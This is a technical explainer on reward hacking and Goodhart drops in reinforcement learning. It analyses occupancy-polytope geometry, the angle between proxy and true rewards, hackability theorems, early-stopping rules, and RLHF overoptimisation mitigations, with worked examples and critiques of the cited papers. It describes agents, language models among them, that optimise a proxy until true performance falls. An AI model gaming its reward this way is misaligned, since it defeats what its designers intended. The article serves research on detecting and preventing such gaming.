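An angle above the critical one doesn't make harm certain, because it also matters in which direction the true reward differs from the proxy. To get an exact condition, we can subtract from r₂ its part along n and take the dot product of the remainder with r₁. If χ is the angle between r₁ and n, the true return falls exactly when

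cos θ < cos ψ · cos χ

The table applies steepest ascent on the same proxy to four different true rewards.

| True reward | Angle from proxy | True return at the start | On reaching the edge | At the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.88, 0.92, −1.8) | 4.4° | 0 | 0.899 | 0.88 |
| (1.2, 0.6, −1.8) | 7.2° | 0 | 0.911 | 1.2 |
| (0.6, 1.2, −1.8) | 14.6° | 0 | 0.889 | 0.6 |
| (1, −1, 0) | 86.3° | 0 | 0.037 | 1 |

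The true return drops in the first and third rows, where the true reward favours the second action over the first. It never drops in the other two rows, although all four angles exceed 3.7°. In the last row, the true reward is almost orthogonal to the proxy, so the first stretch raises the true return only slightly. The second stretch raises it much more, because both rewards favour the first action over the second.

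A small angle doesn't rule out a drop either, because the critical angle can be even smaller. For the proxy (1, 0.98, −1.98), for example, the critical angle is 0.3°. But a small angle does keep the drop small, because sin θ limits the loss on any stretch. In the first row of the table, the drop is only 0.019.

### Why the risk grows with each turn

Karwowski and colleagues prove that under steepest ascent, the proxy return gained per unit of distance never increases from one stretch to the next. Because the polytope is convex, the agent could go straight from the start of one stretch to the end of the next. This shortcut would give the same total gain over no more distance than the two stretches combined. If the later stretch had a higher rate of gain than the earlier one, the shortcut would too, but this is impossible because the earlier stretch already followed the direction with the highest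 rate available.

The rate of gain on a face is |r₂| sin ψ, where ψ is the critical angle. The rate falls at each turn, so ψ falls too, and a smaller error in the proxy is enough to make harm possible. In the three-action example, the rate falls from 2.21 on the first stretch to 0.14 on the second.

We can also estimate how likely harm is. Suppose the true reward is at an angle θ below 90° from the proxy, and all directions of error are equally likely. Let u and w be vectors of length 1, both perpendicular to r₂, that point from r₂ towards r₁ and towards m. Then the true return falls on the face exactly when

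u · w < −tan ψ / tan θ

The right-hand side gets closer to zero as θ grows and as ψ shrinks, so the probability of harm is higher for worse proxies and on later faces. This probability never exceeds one half on any one stretch, because u · w is as likely to be positive as negative. Real errors in a reward are rarely random in this way, so a designer shouldn't rely on this bound.

The true return can also fall along one face and rise again on the next. Suppose there are four actions, with proxy reward (3, 2, 0, −5) and true reward (1, 0, 2, −3), which are 38.7° apart. From the uniform policy, steepest ascent on the proxy first eliminates the fourth action and reaches (0.4, 0.35, 0.25, 0), with a true return of 0.9. It then eliminates the third action, which is the best one under the true reward, and reaches (0.6, 0.4, 0, 0), with a true return of 0.6. Finally, it shifts all the probability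 to the first action, and the true return rises to 1. Stopping at the first sign of a decline would have given a true return of about 0.9, slightly less than the final value.

Paths with several turns also occur in environments with more than one state. Karwowski and colleagues ran steepest ascent in an environment with three states and two actions, which has a three-dimensional polytope and eight deterministic policies. The cosine of the angle between the direction of travel and the proxy fell in steps, one each time the path met a new part of the boundary.

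### Unhackable proxies

The face condition describes what happens along one particular path. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe et al., 2022) gives a definition that doesn't depend on the path. Two rewards are hackable if they rank at least one pair of policies in opposite orders. If no such pair exists, the proxy is unhackable, and raising its return can never lower the true return.

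This is a very demanding standard. Skalse and colleagues prove that on the set of all policies, two non-trivial rewards are unhackable only if they order all policies identically, which means that the projected angle is zero. We can see why by scaling r₁ and r₂ to length 1 and taking a small step from any interior policy in the direction r₂ − r₁. The proxy return then changes in proportion to

r₂ · (r₂ − r₁) = 1 − cos θ

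and the true return in proportion to

r₁ · (r₂ − r₁) = cos θ − 1

For any angle above zero, the proxy return rises and the true return falls.

Considering only a small region of policies does not help, because the step can be as small as we like. Skalse and colleagues show that the theorem still holds if we allow only policies whose return is within some margin of the best, or only nearly deterministic policies. Both sets contain a small ball of policies, which is enough for the argument.

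The theorem doesn't apply to finite sets of policies. In an example from the paper, a household robot chooses which of three rooms to clean. The true reward is 1 for each room, and the proxy is 1 for the attic and the bedroom but 0 for the kitchen. The two rewards never rank two sets of rooms in opposite orders, so this proxy is unhackable as long as the robot doesn't randomise its choices. If the proxy rewarded only the attic, it would be hackable, because cleaning the attic alone would earn a higher proxy reward than cleaning the other two rooms, but a lower true reward.

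This protection fails if the robot can act randomly. If it tosses a coin to decide whether to clean the attic, and cleans nothing else, its expected return is 0.5 under both rewards. If it cleans only the kitchen instead, its return is 0 under the first proxy and 1 under the true reward, so the two rewards rank these policies in opposite orders.

Skalse and colleagues state that every finite set containing at least two policies with different occupancy measures allows an unhackable proxy that is neither trivial nor equivalent to the true reward. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects this by also requiring that the occupancy measures do not all lie on one line. With two policies, for example, any two non-trivial rewards rank them either the same way or in opposite ways, so a non-trivial proxy is either equivalent to the true reward or hackable. The paper also applies the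 idea to errors in the transition function, and proves that disagreements about the order of policies are again essentially unavoidable on large policy sets. In this case, however, even a finite set doesn't guarantee an exception.

### A disagreement somewhere and a drop along the path

A proxy can be hackable without causing a Goodhart drop. With the true reward (1.2, 0.6, −1.8), steepest ascent on the proxy (1, 0.8, −1.8) raises the true return throughout. But the two rewards are 7.2° apart, so by the theorem they must rank some pair of policies differently. If we start from the uniform policy and move 12 percentage points of probability from the first action and 2 from the third to the second, the proxy return rises by 0.028 and the true return falls by 0.024. Steepest ascent never makes this change, because other directions raise the proxy return much faster.

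Skalse and colleagues acknowledge this limitation, writing that hackability is "far from a guarantee of hacking". Many of the disagreements involve behaviour with a low proxy return and a high true return, and an agent optimising the proxy is unlikely to come across complex behaviour of this kind. Their example is an agent learning to wash dishes, which is very unlikely to solve climate change along the way. They still chose a strict definition because the course of training is hard to predict, and a proxy that meets the definition is safe whatever course training takes.

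*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) uses a less strict definition from 2024 work by Laidlaw and colleagues. Under this definition, the proxy must correlate with the true reward on the behaviour of some reference policy. Hacking then occurs if the optimal policy for the proxy has a lower true return than the reference policy.

Under this definition, whether optimising the proxy counts as hacking depends on the reference policy. In the main example, with the true reward (0.6, 1.2, −1.8), fully optimising the proxy gives a true return of 0.6. The uniform policy's true return is 0, so there is no hacking relative to it, despite the Goodhart drop. If the reference policy instead takes the three actions with probabilities of 50%, 48% and 2%, the two rewards still have a correlation of 0.60 on its behaviour, but its true return is 0.84, so fully optimising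 the proxy counts as hacking.

### How real training differs from steepest ascent

Karwowski and colleagues expect most training algorithms to roughly follow the path of steepest ascent, because it resembles gradient-based methods. This is an assumption, and most of their experiments satisfy it only approximately. They calculate Boltzmann-rational or causal entropy policies with less and less randomness, because computing the steepest path is infeasible in large environments.

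Müller and Cayci (2024), in *Optimal Rates of Convergence for Entropy Regularization in Discounted Markov Decision Processes*, prove that the causal entropy policies also follow a gradient path, but one that uses a different measure of distance. As the entropy weight falls, the probability of each action changes at a rate proportional to

π(a | s) · A(s, a)

where the advantage A(s, a) is how much better it is to take action a now than to follow the current policy. The factor π(a | s) makes rare actions disappear slowly. Their probabilities approach zero without reaching it, so the path bends gradually near a face instead of turning sharply on it.

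The three-action example has only one state, so the Boltzmann-rational and causal entropy models coincide and we can calculate the entropy path by raising β from zero. The true return on this path peaks at 0.837, when β is about 1.8 and the agent still takes the third action 0.4% of the time. Under steepest ascent, it peaks at 0.889. Both paths end at the same policy, with a true return of 0.6. The student who could study, cheat or idle also does worse on the entropy path, where studying peaks at 42% of the time, compared with 47% under steepest ascent.

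The choice of path can remove the initial rise. Suppose the agent starts with a policy that takes the first two actions 49.95% of the time each and the third 0.1% of the time. On the entropy path, the true return changes in proportion to the covariance of the two rewards under the current policy. This covariance is −0.023 at the start, so the true return falls from the beginning, although the angle is still 14.6°. Steepest ascent would raise the true return at first, but only by 0.003 before reaching the edge. An agent that starts close to a face can gain little true return from the first stretch on either path.

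Karwowski and colleagues' proof that the rate of gain never increases relies on Euclidean distance, so it doesn't automatically apply to training methods that follow other paths. Müller and Montúfar (2022), in *Geometry and convergence of natural policy gradient methods*, analyse a family of algorithms that measure the size of a change to the policy in different ways, with Euclidean distance as one case. Ordinary policy gradient methods take the steepest direction in the space of the policy's parameters, so their path also depends on how the parameters determine the policy. With some parametrisations, they can get stuck at a poor policy.

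The flat faces are a simplification too. Müller and Montúfar point out that if the agent can't fully observe the state, the achievable occupancy measures form a region with curved boundaries instead of a polytope. The path can turn continuously along these boundaries, so each piece has no single critical angle.

Language models fit the assumptions even less well. A reader commenting on Karwowski and colleagues' online summary of their paper argues that reinforcement learning on language models is probably extremely unlike gradient ascent in the occupancy polytope. If so, a drop in a language model's performance on the true reward isn't by itself evidence for the geometric explanation.

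Another reader, John Wentworth, objects that the explanation misses the main cause of Goodhart's law, which is that a proxy can stop resembling the goal once behaviour changes. His example is a British bounty on dead snakes, which led people to farm snakes. A co-author of the paper replies that many such cases involve two rewards that seem close on the behaviour seen so far but have a large angle between them. The polytope includes policies that farm snakes, even if nobody has tried them yet, and the projected angle accounts for them. This reply fits the snake bounty into the geometry, but it also means that good agreement on past behaviour is weak evidence of a small angle.

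## How well the angle predicts the drop in experiments

If the geometric explanation is right, proxies at a larger angle from the true reward should cause larger and earlier Goodhart drops. Karwowski and colleagues found both effects when they optimised thousands of proxies in small simulated environments, but the angle explained only about a tenth of the variation.

### Environments, proxies and pressure

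The experiment used four types of environment:

- Grids up to 14 cells wide, in which the agent moves in four directions or waits, and two opposite corners end the episode.
- Cliffs, which are grids with a dangerous bottom row and a 50% chance of slipping into it from any neighbouring cell.
- Random environments with 2 to 512 states and randomly drawn transition probabilities.
- Trees, in which each action leads to a different branch. Half of the end points finish the episode and the others lead back to the root.

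The rewards were also random, but in most environments final states earned between 0 and 1 and all other states between −1 and 0. The team then set between 10% and 90% of the values to zero.

In each environment, the team drew a true reward R₁ and a second reward R₂, and made ten proxies by mixing them:

Rₜ = (1 − t)R₁ + tR₂

The proxy changes from the true reward at t = 0 to the second reward at t = 1. The team optimised each proxy with both causal entropy and Boltzmann-rational policies. A parameter α sets how random each policy is (for the Boltzmann model, α = 1/β). The team measured optimisation pressure as λ = e^(−α), which runs from 0 for a random policy to 1 for an optimal one, and tried 27 values of λ between 0.01 and 0.99.

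The experiment produced 30,400 data points from 15,200 proxies, with one point per proxy for each of two types of policy. The proxies were made from 1,520 pairs of random rewards. Proxies from the same pair are closely related, so the experiment provides less independent evidence than 30,400 unrelated data points would.

### Normalised drop height

Karwowski and colleagues measure a drop by its normalised drop height (NDH). They rescale true returns so that the worst policy scores 0 and the best scores 1, and then calculate

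NDH = highest true return at any pressure − true return at full pressure

In the earlier example with three actions and an angle of 14.6°, true returns range from −1.8 to 1.2. On the entropy path, the true return peaks at 0.837 and ends at 0.6. Dividing this drop of 0.237 by the range of 3 gives an NDH of 0.079.

The sign of this measure differs between versions of the paper. In the preprint, Karwowski and colleagues subtract the peak from the final return, which can never give a positive number. The published version corrects the definition in the main text but not in an appendix. Both versions treat an NDH above zero as a drop, so the formula above is the intended one.

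The NDH misses some kinds of harm. It is zero when the true return dips and then recovers fully, as it does under steepest ascent in the earlier example with four actions. It also misses drops that begin only at very high optimisation pressure. At λ = 0.99, a Boltzmann-rational agent still chooses almost evenly between two actions if the proxy values one only 0.001 more than the other. The NDH is also positive when the true return falls from the start, which isn't a Goodhart drop.

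The team also designed four more complicated measures, such as one based on how strongly true return correlates with pressure before and after the peak. All five were highly correlated with each other on a separate set of training curves, so the choice of measure probably matters little.

### How often a drop occurred

A drop occurred in 19.3% of cases, at about the same rate for causal entropy policies as for Boltzmann-rational ones. This figure includes every drop, however small, and small drops were much more common than large ones.

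The 19.3% depends heavily on how the team made the proxies. As t rises, the proxy gives less weight to the true reward, so the true return of the proxy's best policy falls or stays the same. When t is small enough, the proxy's best policy is normally still the best policy for the true reward, so fully optimising the proxy gives the highest possible true return and the NDH is zero. A set of proxies with more small values of t would therefore show fewer drops.

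Both rewards in each pair also favour reaching a final state and penalise delay, so even the proxy at t = 1 often encourages much of the same behaviour as the true reward. Karwowski and colleagues note that random vectors in many dimensions are nearly orthogonal, so the proxies should cover a wide range of angles. But that holds for vectors whose entries average zero, unlike these rewards.

For these reasons, 19.3% is not an estimate of how often real proxies cause harm, but it does show that drops occur even when nobody designs the proxy to cause them.

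### Correlations with the angle and other factors

To find out what affects the size of a drop, the team ran further experiments in random environments, varying one factor at a time. The environments normally had 8 to 64 states, 2 to 16 actions and a discount rate of 0.9.

| Factor | Correlation with NDH | Share of variation explained |
|---|---|---|
| Angle between proxy and true reward | 0.29 | 8% |
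| Sparsity of the rewards | −0.09 | 0.8% |
| Discount rate | 0.07 | 0.5% |
| Number of actions | −0.06 | 0.4% |
| Randomness of the transitions | 0.03 | 0.1% |
| Number of states | −0.01 | None detected |

The angle has by far the strongest effect. If the paper gives angles in radians, its fitted line predicts an average drop of 1% of the range of returns at 45° and 3% at 90°. Below about 19° the line predicts a negative drop, which is impossible, so the true relationship must be curved. A better-fitting curve might explain somewhat more than 8% of the variation.

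Larger angles also went with earlier peaks (r = −0.34), and the angle explained 12% of the variation in where the peak fell. The fitted line puts the peak at λ = 0.91 (α = 0.09) for an angle of 45° and at λ = 0.83 (α = 0.19) for 90°. As α decreases, the true return therefore starts to fall at about twice the value for 90° as for 45°.

The paper reports extremely small p-values for both correlations, but these are calculated as if all the data points were independent. The captions give a sample size of 1,000, whereas the confidence intervals for the size of the drop imply about 10,000 points, presumably ten proxies in each of 1,000 environments. A correlation of 0.29 would be very unlikely to arise by chance even with only 1,000 independent points, so the effect is almost certainly real in these environments.

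The other effects are weak, although the discount rate noticeably changes the average drop. The fitted drop roughly triples, from 0.3% to 1.0% of the range, as the discount rate goes from 0 to 1, so a bad proxy does more harm when agents look further ahead. The number of actions has a statistically significant but small effect, though Karwowski and colleagues call it surprisingly significant. Going from 2 actions to 16 lowers the fitted drop from about 0.85% to 0.70%.

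The result for sparsity is hard to interpret because the sparsity setting presumably has a different meaning in these further experiments. In the main experiment, it is the fraction of reward values that the team replaced with zero. In the further experiments its normal value is 1, which would make every reward zero under that definition.

Karwowski and colleagues found no effect of the number of states, including in a repeat with larger environments. They take this as a sign that Goodhart's law will matter in more realistic settings. However, their random environments don't become more realistic as they grow. With 512 states, every action can lead to any state, and even the most likely next state typically has a probability of only about 1.3%. The agent therefore has little control over where it goes, unlike in a large environment where it can carry out a long plan.

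### Why the angle explains so little

Both main correlations agree in direction with the theory. Their weakness is consistent with it too, because the face condition also depends on the tilt of the polytope's boundary and the direction of the error, which the correlations ignore.

In the example with three actions, the drop depends on which side of the proxy the true reward lies. The proxy is (1, 0.8, −1.8), and the true reward, (0.6, 1.2, −1.8), is 14.6° away from it, which gives an NDH of 0.079. If the true reward were instead (1.37, 0.37, −1.74), which is 14.6° away on the other side, there would be no drop, because it ranks the three actions in the same order as the proxy. The fitted line predicts a drop of about zero in both cases.

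The drop can also be much larger than the line predicts. For the student whose marks reward cheating slightly more than studying, the angle is 65° and the NDH is 0.42, about twenty times the predicted value.

Ten proxies from the same pair differ from the true reward in the same direction, by different amounts. The angle may therefore predict drops much better within a pair than across all pairs, but Karwowski and colleagues don't report correlations within pairs. They do give one example, an environment with two states, two actions and two proxies, in which only one proxy causes a drop. According to the listed rewards, this proxy is the one farther from the true reward, since the other lies exactly halfway between it and the true reward. The paper's text instead describes it as the closer proxy, which would contradict the theory.

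Errors designed to do harm can be confined to a few transitions. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* describes three random environments in which the researchers added a bonus to the three transitions that a policy with low true return used most. The bonus was large enough to make the best policy under the proxy a bad one. The resulting policies were at the 12th, 17th and 19th percentiles of true return. Random mixing would rarely produce an error aimed so precisely at bad behaviour. However, the bonus may have been large, so the result doesn't show that a small angle can do this much damage.

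The training method matters as well. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) analyses policy gradient training when the proxy gives some reward to a mediocre output. The effect depends on how similar the policy's internal features are for that output and the best one. If the features point in opposing directions, the mediocre output slows training further and can stop the policy from ever reaching the best output. If they are extremely similar, rewarding the mediocre output may be necessary for reaching the best one. The angle between the two rewards doesn't depend on these features, so it can't be used to tell the two cases apart.

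### Larger environments and realistic proxies

Nobody appears to have published a replication of the angle result in 2025 or 2026, or a test of it in larger environments. One obstacle is that computing the angle requires a projection, and Karwowski and colleagues say the standard formula for it takes too much computation when there are many states. They designed an alternative that uses optimisation to search for the right potential shaping, but did not implement it.

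A reader commenting on Karwowski and colleagues' online summary calls their choice of random rewards "an extremely dubious assumption". Mixing in a random reward spreads the error across the whole environment, whereas a proxy like the snake bounty fails only once behaviour changes.

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) study proxies of this more realistic kind in *Correlated Proxies*. Their environments include simulations of traffic control, pandemic response and blood glucose regulation, as well as a language model. In the traffic simulator, a few autonomous cars try to reduce everyone's commuting time, and the proxy is average speed. In every environment, optimising the proxy reduced the true return below that of an ordinary base policy, which counts as hacking under the correlation-based definition described earlier.

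Harm from imperfect proxies also occurs outside toy environments. But Laidlaw and colleagues deliberately used environments where such harm was already known to occur and tested one proxy in each, so their results can't show how often it happens or whether closer proxies do less damage.

Their correlation also differs from the projected angle because it generally gives more weight to the states and actions that the base policy visits often, and none to those it never visits. Potential shaping can also change the correlation without changing the angle. With one state and a base policy that chooses uniformly at random, the correlation equals the cosine of the angle.

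Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, connect this correlation to the loss of true return. If r is the correlation, they prove that a policy's gain in true return over the base policy is at least

r · P − √(1 − r²) · Q

P is the gain in proxy return, and Q measures how far the policy has moved in directions that don't affect the proxy return. All the quantities are in standard deviations under the base policy. In the example with three actions, starting from the uniform policy, Q stays at zero until steepest ascent reaches the edge of the triangle, then grows. In ordinary units, the bound falls from 0.889 at the edge to 0.6 at the end. It equals the true return at both points because the error in this proxy points in the worst possible direction.

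The bound holds only for policies that stay within the states and actions the base policy sometimes uses. Outside them, the correlation doesn't limit how bad the true reward can be. Liu and colleagues tested policies in five environments over a wide range of correlations, but only to compare training methods. They found that training against the worst reward consistent with the correlation gave higher and steadier returns than Laidlaw and colleagues' method, which penalises departures from the base policy. This comparison doesn't show how the size of a Goodhart drop varies with the correlation or the angle.

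## Using a bound on the angle to decide when to stop optimising

A designer who doesn't know the true reward can't tell when true return starts to fall. But Karwowski and colleagues prove that a designer who knows the true reward lies within some angle θ of the proxy can stop optimising before that happens. However, the agent often stops while its true return is still rising, and in their experiments stopping early lost more true return on average than it preserved.

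### The stopping theorem

Suppose that training moves an agent from policy π to policy π′, and let v = η′ − η be the change in its occupancy measure. We can call every reward within θ of the proxy a candidate, since it might be the true one. The theorem says that, for θ up to 90°, the step lowers the return under at least one candidate exactly when

(J₂(π′) − J₂(π)) / |v| < sin θ · |r₂|

The left side is the proxy return gained per unit of movement in the occupancy measure. The right side is a threshold that depends only on the proxy and the bound.

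To prove this, let φ be the angle between v and r₂. The proxy gain is |r₂||v| cos φ, so the inequality holds exactly when cos φ < sin θ, or equivalently when φ > 90° − θ. Return falls under a candidate when that candidate is more than 90° from v, and no candidate is further from v than φ + θ. If φ is at most 90° − θ, this sum is at most 90°, so return does not fall under any candidate. If φ is larger, we can turn r₂ away from v by up to θ and reach a candidate more than 90° from v.

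The paper allows θ up to 180°, but the formula fails above 90°, where sin θ decreases. At 180° every reward is a candidate, including the exact opposite of the proxy, so any step that raises the proxy return could lower the true return. Yet the formula gives a threshold of zero, which would allow all such steps.

On a face with critical angle ψ, steepest ascent gains |r₂| sin ψ per unit of distance, so the gain is below the threshold exactly when θ > ψ. Comparing the gain with the threshold is therefore equivalent to checking the earlier condition for harm on a face, but we can do it from two policies without knowing where the faces are.

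### Applying the rule

To turn the theorem into a stopping rule, we compute the next policy and stop at the current one if the gain per unit of movement is below the threshold. We follow the theorem rather than the paper's pseudocode, which reverses the inequality and would end training at the starting policy, where the gain is usually highest.

In the earlier example with three actions, the proxy has length 2.209 and the true reward is 14.6° away, which gives a threshold of 0.556. Steepest ascent gains 2.209 per unit of distance until it reaches the edge of the triangle, where the agent no longer takes the third action. Moving along the edge would gain only 0.141 per unit, which is below the threshold, so the rule stops the ascent there.

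If the true reward is (0.6, 1.2, −1.8), this is the best point on the path, and stopping avoids losing 0.289 of true return. But the designer knows only the bound, and the true reward could equally be (1.2, 0.6, −1.8), which is 7.2° from the proxy. In that case continuing would raise the true return from 0.911 to 1.2, so stopping gives up 0.289. If the true reward is (1.37, 0.37, −1.74), which is 14.6° from the proxy on the opposite side from the first reward, stopping gives up 0.478.

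The theorem applies to any two policies, however far apart. Moving from the uniform policy to the proxy's best policy gains 1.22 per unit of distance, well above the threshold, so full optimisation is better than no training under every candidate. A designer who only wants to improve on the starting policy can compare each new policy with the starting policy, and can often train for longer as a result.

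### Worst-case return

Karwowski and colleagues also state that the rule is optimal in the worst case if the gain per unit of movement never rises from one step to the next. Steepest ascent has this property. They say the stopping point then has the highest guaranteed return of any policy on the path, where a policy's guaranteed return is its lowest return across all candidate rewards of a fixed length.

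Up to the stopping point, no step lowers the return under any candidate reward, so the guaranteed return can't fall. The rule may stop too soon if the gain rises again later in training, but it still prevents a drop in return.

The guaranteed return can keep rising after the stopping point, however, because the candidate whose return falls on the next step may not be the one with the lowest return. In the earlier example with four actions, the proxy is (3, 2, 0, −5). With a bound of 7° the threshold is 0.75, and the last stretch of the path gains 0.71 per unit of distance, so the rule stops at the policy (0.6, 0.4, 0, 0). If every candidate has the same length as the proxy, this policy guarantees a return of 2.35, while fully optimising the proxy guarantees 2.44. No candidate loses more than 0.025 on the last stretch, and those that lose start from a return above 2.35.

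The claim of optimality holds in the three-action example. The path runs straight along r₂ until it meets the edge, so all the candidates at the full 14.6° are tied for the lowest return there, and any further movement lowers the return under one of them. In general, the rule finds the last point on a path that the agent can reach without risking a fall in return along the way, but another point may have a better guarantee.

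To get the best guarantee, we can maximise it directly over all policies. Split the projected occupancy measure into a component p along r₂ and a perpendicular part of length q. Among candidates of length |r₂|, the lowest return is

|r₂| · (p cos θ − q sin θ)

so the best policy maximises p − q tan θ. Perpendicular movement earns nothing under the proxy, but some candidate penalises it. The price of a unit of such movement is 0.12 when θ is 7° and 1 when θ is 45°, and it grows without limit as θ approaches 90°. The guaranteed return is the minimum of many linear functions, so it is concave, and a search that finds a local maximum has found the global one. In the three-action example this method gives the same policy as the stopping rule. In the four-action example with a bound of 7°, it gives the fully optimised policy.

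Liu and colleagues prove a bound of the same form for correlated proxies, with the correlation in place of cos θ. Their measure of movement from a base policy gives more weight to states and actions that this policy rarely visits.

### How much the rule cost in experiments

Karwowski and colleagues tested the stopping rule on the proxies from their main experiment, using the exact angle between each proxy and the true reward. They again followed causal entropy and Boltzmann-rational policies instead of steepest ascent. The rule prevented a drop in true return in every case. The amount of true return the agents lost compared with fully optimising the proxy is more informative, because the theorem already guarantees no drop when the angle is correct.

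| Environment | Mean loss, Boltzmann | Mean loss, causal entropy | Median loss, Boltzmann | Median loss, causal entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cliff | 43.8% | 44.5% | 42.3% | 44.4% |
| Grid with a penalty-free path | 40.5% | 41.2% | 37.2% | 36.1% |
| Ordinary grid | 31.0% | 28.8% | 21.7% | 21.1% |
| Tree | 21.2% | 20.1% | 9.1% | 9.6% |
| Random | 10.1% | 10.4% | 0.1% | 0.1% |

In random environments the typical loss was negligible, but a quarter of the runs lost 14% or more. In every type of environment, some runs lost almost everything. Losses were smaller when θ was small.

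Much of this loss was unavoidable for such a cautious rule. Full optimisation caused a drop in only 19.3% of cases, and in the others stopping early could at best break even. Even when there was a drop, the line the team fitted to the results predicts a loss of 39% for the smallest drops and a net gain only for drops above about 21% of the range of returns. Drops that large were rare.

The choice of path may also have added to the losses. Steepest ascent passes the test for any θ up to 90° as long as it has not met a face. The entropy path bends from the start, and when θ is close to 90°, even a slight bend takes the gain below the threshold.

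Karwowski and colleagues also give an upper limit on how far the stopped policy can fall short of the best one. With both rewards scaled to length 1, it is

D − d cos θ

where D is the diameter of the polytope and d is the distance from the starting policy. In the three-action example, this allows a shortfall of 2.29 when the actual one is 0.31. The proof also treats all movement as progress along r₂, which is correct only until the path first turns.

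Karwowski and colleagues recommend early stopping mainly where avoiding a drop is essential. This seems right for the current rule, because ignoring it would have given better results on average in these experiments.

### When the bound is too small

The guarantee also depends on θ being a true upper bound. Suppose the designer in the three-action example believes the true reward is within 3° of the proxy, when it is 14.6° away. The threshold is then 0.116, the edge passes the test at 0.141, and the agent continues to the end of the path. It loses 0.289, the same as an agent without a stopping rule. A bound of 4° is also far too small, but it would have stopped the agent in the right place, because the critical angle of the edge is 3.7°. The designer gets no warning in either case, since the proxy return rises throughout.

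A designer might estimate θ from expert judgements of the agent's behaviour, or do without a bound and monitor some measure of true performance instead. *EvalStop* (2026) takes the second approach for platforms that run many RLHF jobs at once, ending a job when its scores on separate evaluations indicate overoptimisation. In simulations with both healthy and overoptimised runs, 98% of the runs it flagged were overoptimised, and it wrongly flagged 1.5% of the healthy ones. Stopping every run at a fixed point, or when the training loss levelled off, either produced far more false alarms or missed many more overoptimised runs. But the method needs evaluations that stay reliable while the reward model fails, and its developers have not yet tested it on real training runs.

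### Estimating occupancy measures in large environments

The rule requires the distance between occupancy measures. We can calculate these measures exactly in a small environment, but in a larger one we have to estimate them from sample runs, which Karwowski and colleagues warn may take a lot of computation and give noisy results. Sampling errors usually make two nearby policies look further apart than they are. This lowers the apparent gain per unit of movement, so noise would tend to stop training too soon.

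Laidlaw and colleagues estimate a similar distance in environments too large to calculate it exactly. They train a neural network to distinguish the states and actions of the current policy from those of a base policy, and use its output to estimate the ratio of the two occupancy measures. The agent's penalty for departing from the base policy depends on the squared difference between the occupancy measures at each state and action, divided by the base policy's value there.

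The table compares this with a penalty on differences in action probabilities, which is closer to standard practice in RLHF. It gives the median true return over five training runs, with the traffic and glucose values in thousands.

| Training method | Traffic | Pandemic | Glucose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 |
| Proxy, no penalty | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 |
| Proxy, penalty on action probabilities | −1.29 | −12.29 | −74.8 |
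| Proxy, penalty on occupancy | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 |
| True reward | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 |

The difference is largest for glucose. Giving slightly too little insulin at each step barely changes the action probabilities, but over time it takes the patient's glucose far outside the healthy range. A penalty on occupancy measures detects this.

These results show that controlling movement in occupancy space is feasible in realistic simulators. However, Laidlaw and colleagues chose the strength of each penalty by its effect on the true return, which a designer normally can't measure. Liu and colleagues found that the network in the original implementation had too little training, so some policies still went to states that the base policy never visits. More training reduced the problem. In the pandemic and glucose simulators they detected no such states, but they note that the network may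 have missed rare ones.

For language models, Ono, Ackermann and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, avoid occupancy measures altogether. Their method compares several answers to the same prompt. Training makes an answer more likely if its reward is above the group's average and less likely if it is below, so the danger is an error in the reward model that reverses the sign of this difference. The last layer of the reward model is linear in a set of internal features. The smallest change to that layer's weights that could reverse the sign is therefore

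|reward − average reward| / |features − average features|

This is the stopping test with features in place of occupancy measures. If the weights may be wrong by up to ε, the sign is reliable when the ratio is above ε. Here ε corresponds to sin θ · |r₂| in the stopping test. Training continues, but answers with a low ratio count for less.

Ono and colleagues measured success by how often a stronger "gold" reward model preferred the trained model's answers. On summarisation and instruction-following tasks, their method beat the alternatives in most settings. But they set ε for each batch to a fixed percentile of that batch's ratios, so it isn't an estimate of the reward model's actual error, and the method has no guarantee like that of the stopping theorem.

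### Asking for better information

An agent that reaches the threshold doesn't have to stop for good. Karwowski and colleagues outline a scheme in which it pauses and asks for a better estimate of the true reward, along with a smaller bound on the remaining angle. It repeats the request until the next step passes the test, and then continues by steepest ascent on the new estimate. (The test printed in their pseudocode is again wrong, and the theorem gives the right one.)

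In the three-action example, the agent can reach the edge without asking for more information about the true reward. Suppose it then learns that the true reward is within 5° of a new proxy, (0.7, 1.1, −1.8). The edge's critical angle for this proxy is 7.3°, which is larger than 5°, so the agent can safely continue, this time towards the second action. If the true reward is (0.6, 1.2, −1.8), the agent's true return rises from 0.889 to 1.2, the highest possible.

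Karwowski and colleagues argue that this scheme always ends at the best policy for the true reward after finitely many requests, provided the bounds shrink towards zero, but their argument overlooks ties. Suppose the first two actions are equally good. Any estimate that slightly favours one of them has a critical angle on the edge equal to its error. The bound is always larger than the error, so the test never passes and the agent keeps making requests, even though it doesn't matter which of the two actions it chooses.

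In practice, no person can supply a whole reward function with a guaranteed bound on its error. People can more easily say which of two behaviours they prefer. At the edge of the triangle, one such answer is enough, because the agent only needs to know whether the first or the second action is better. The agent can use the angle to decide when to ask, but the answer has to show the direction of the error.

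Later work on asking people for feedback has not adopted the angle test, but some of it uses related signals. *Selective Progress-Aware Querying for Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (2025) proposes that a robot ask for help only when its learning stalls or gets worse. Slow progress also triggers the stopping rule, but the rule measures progress per unit of movement in the occupancy measure. An agent that changes its behaviour quickly could therefore gain proxy return at every training step and still be below the threshold.

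*Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) focuses on what a robot should ask its teacher. The robot identifies which features of a task the teacher conveyed poorly, asks the teacher to compare behaviours that differ in those features, and explains what each question is about. In a user study, choosing questions this way and explaining them each significantly improved the learned reward, and doing both worked better than either alone.

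*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* uses preferences to correct a faulty proxy reward. Its method, Preference-Based Reward Repair (PBRR), trains a policy on the proxy and collects preferences between that policy's behaviour and a reference policy's. It then learns a correction to add to the proxy, and repeats the process. PBRR discourages corrections where the proxy ranks two runs correctly. If the ranking is wrong, it favours lowering the reward of the worse run, on the assumption that harmful errors usually make bad behaviour look good.

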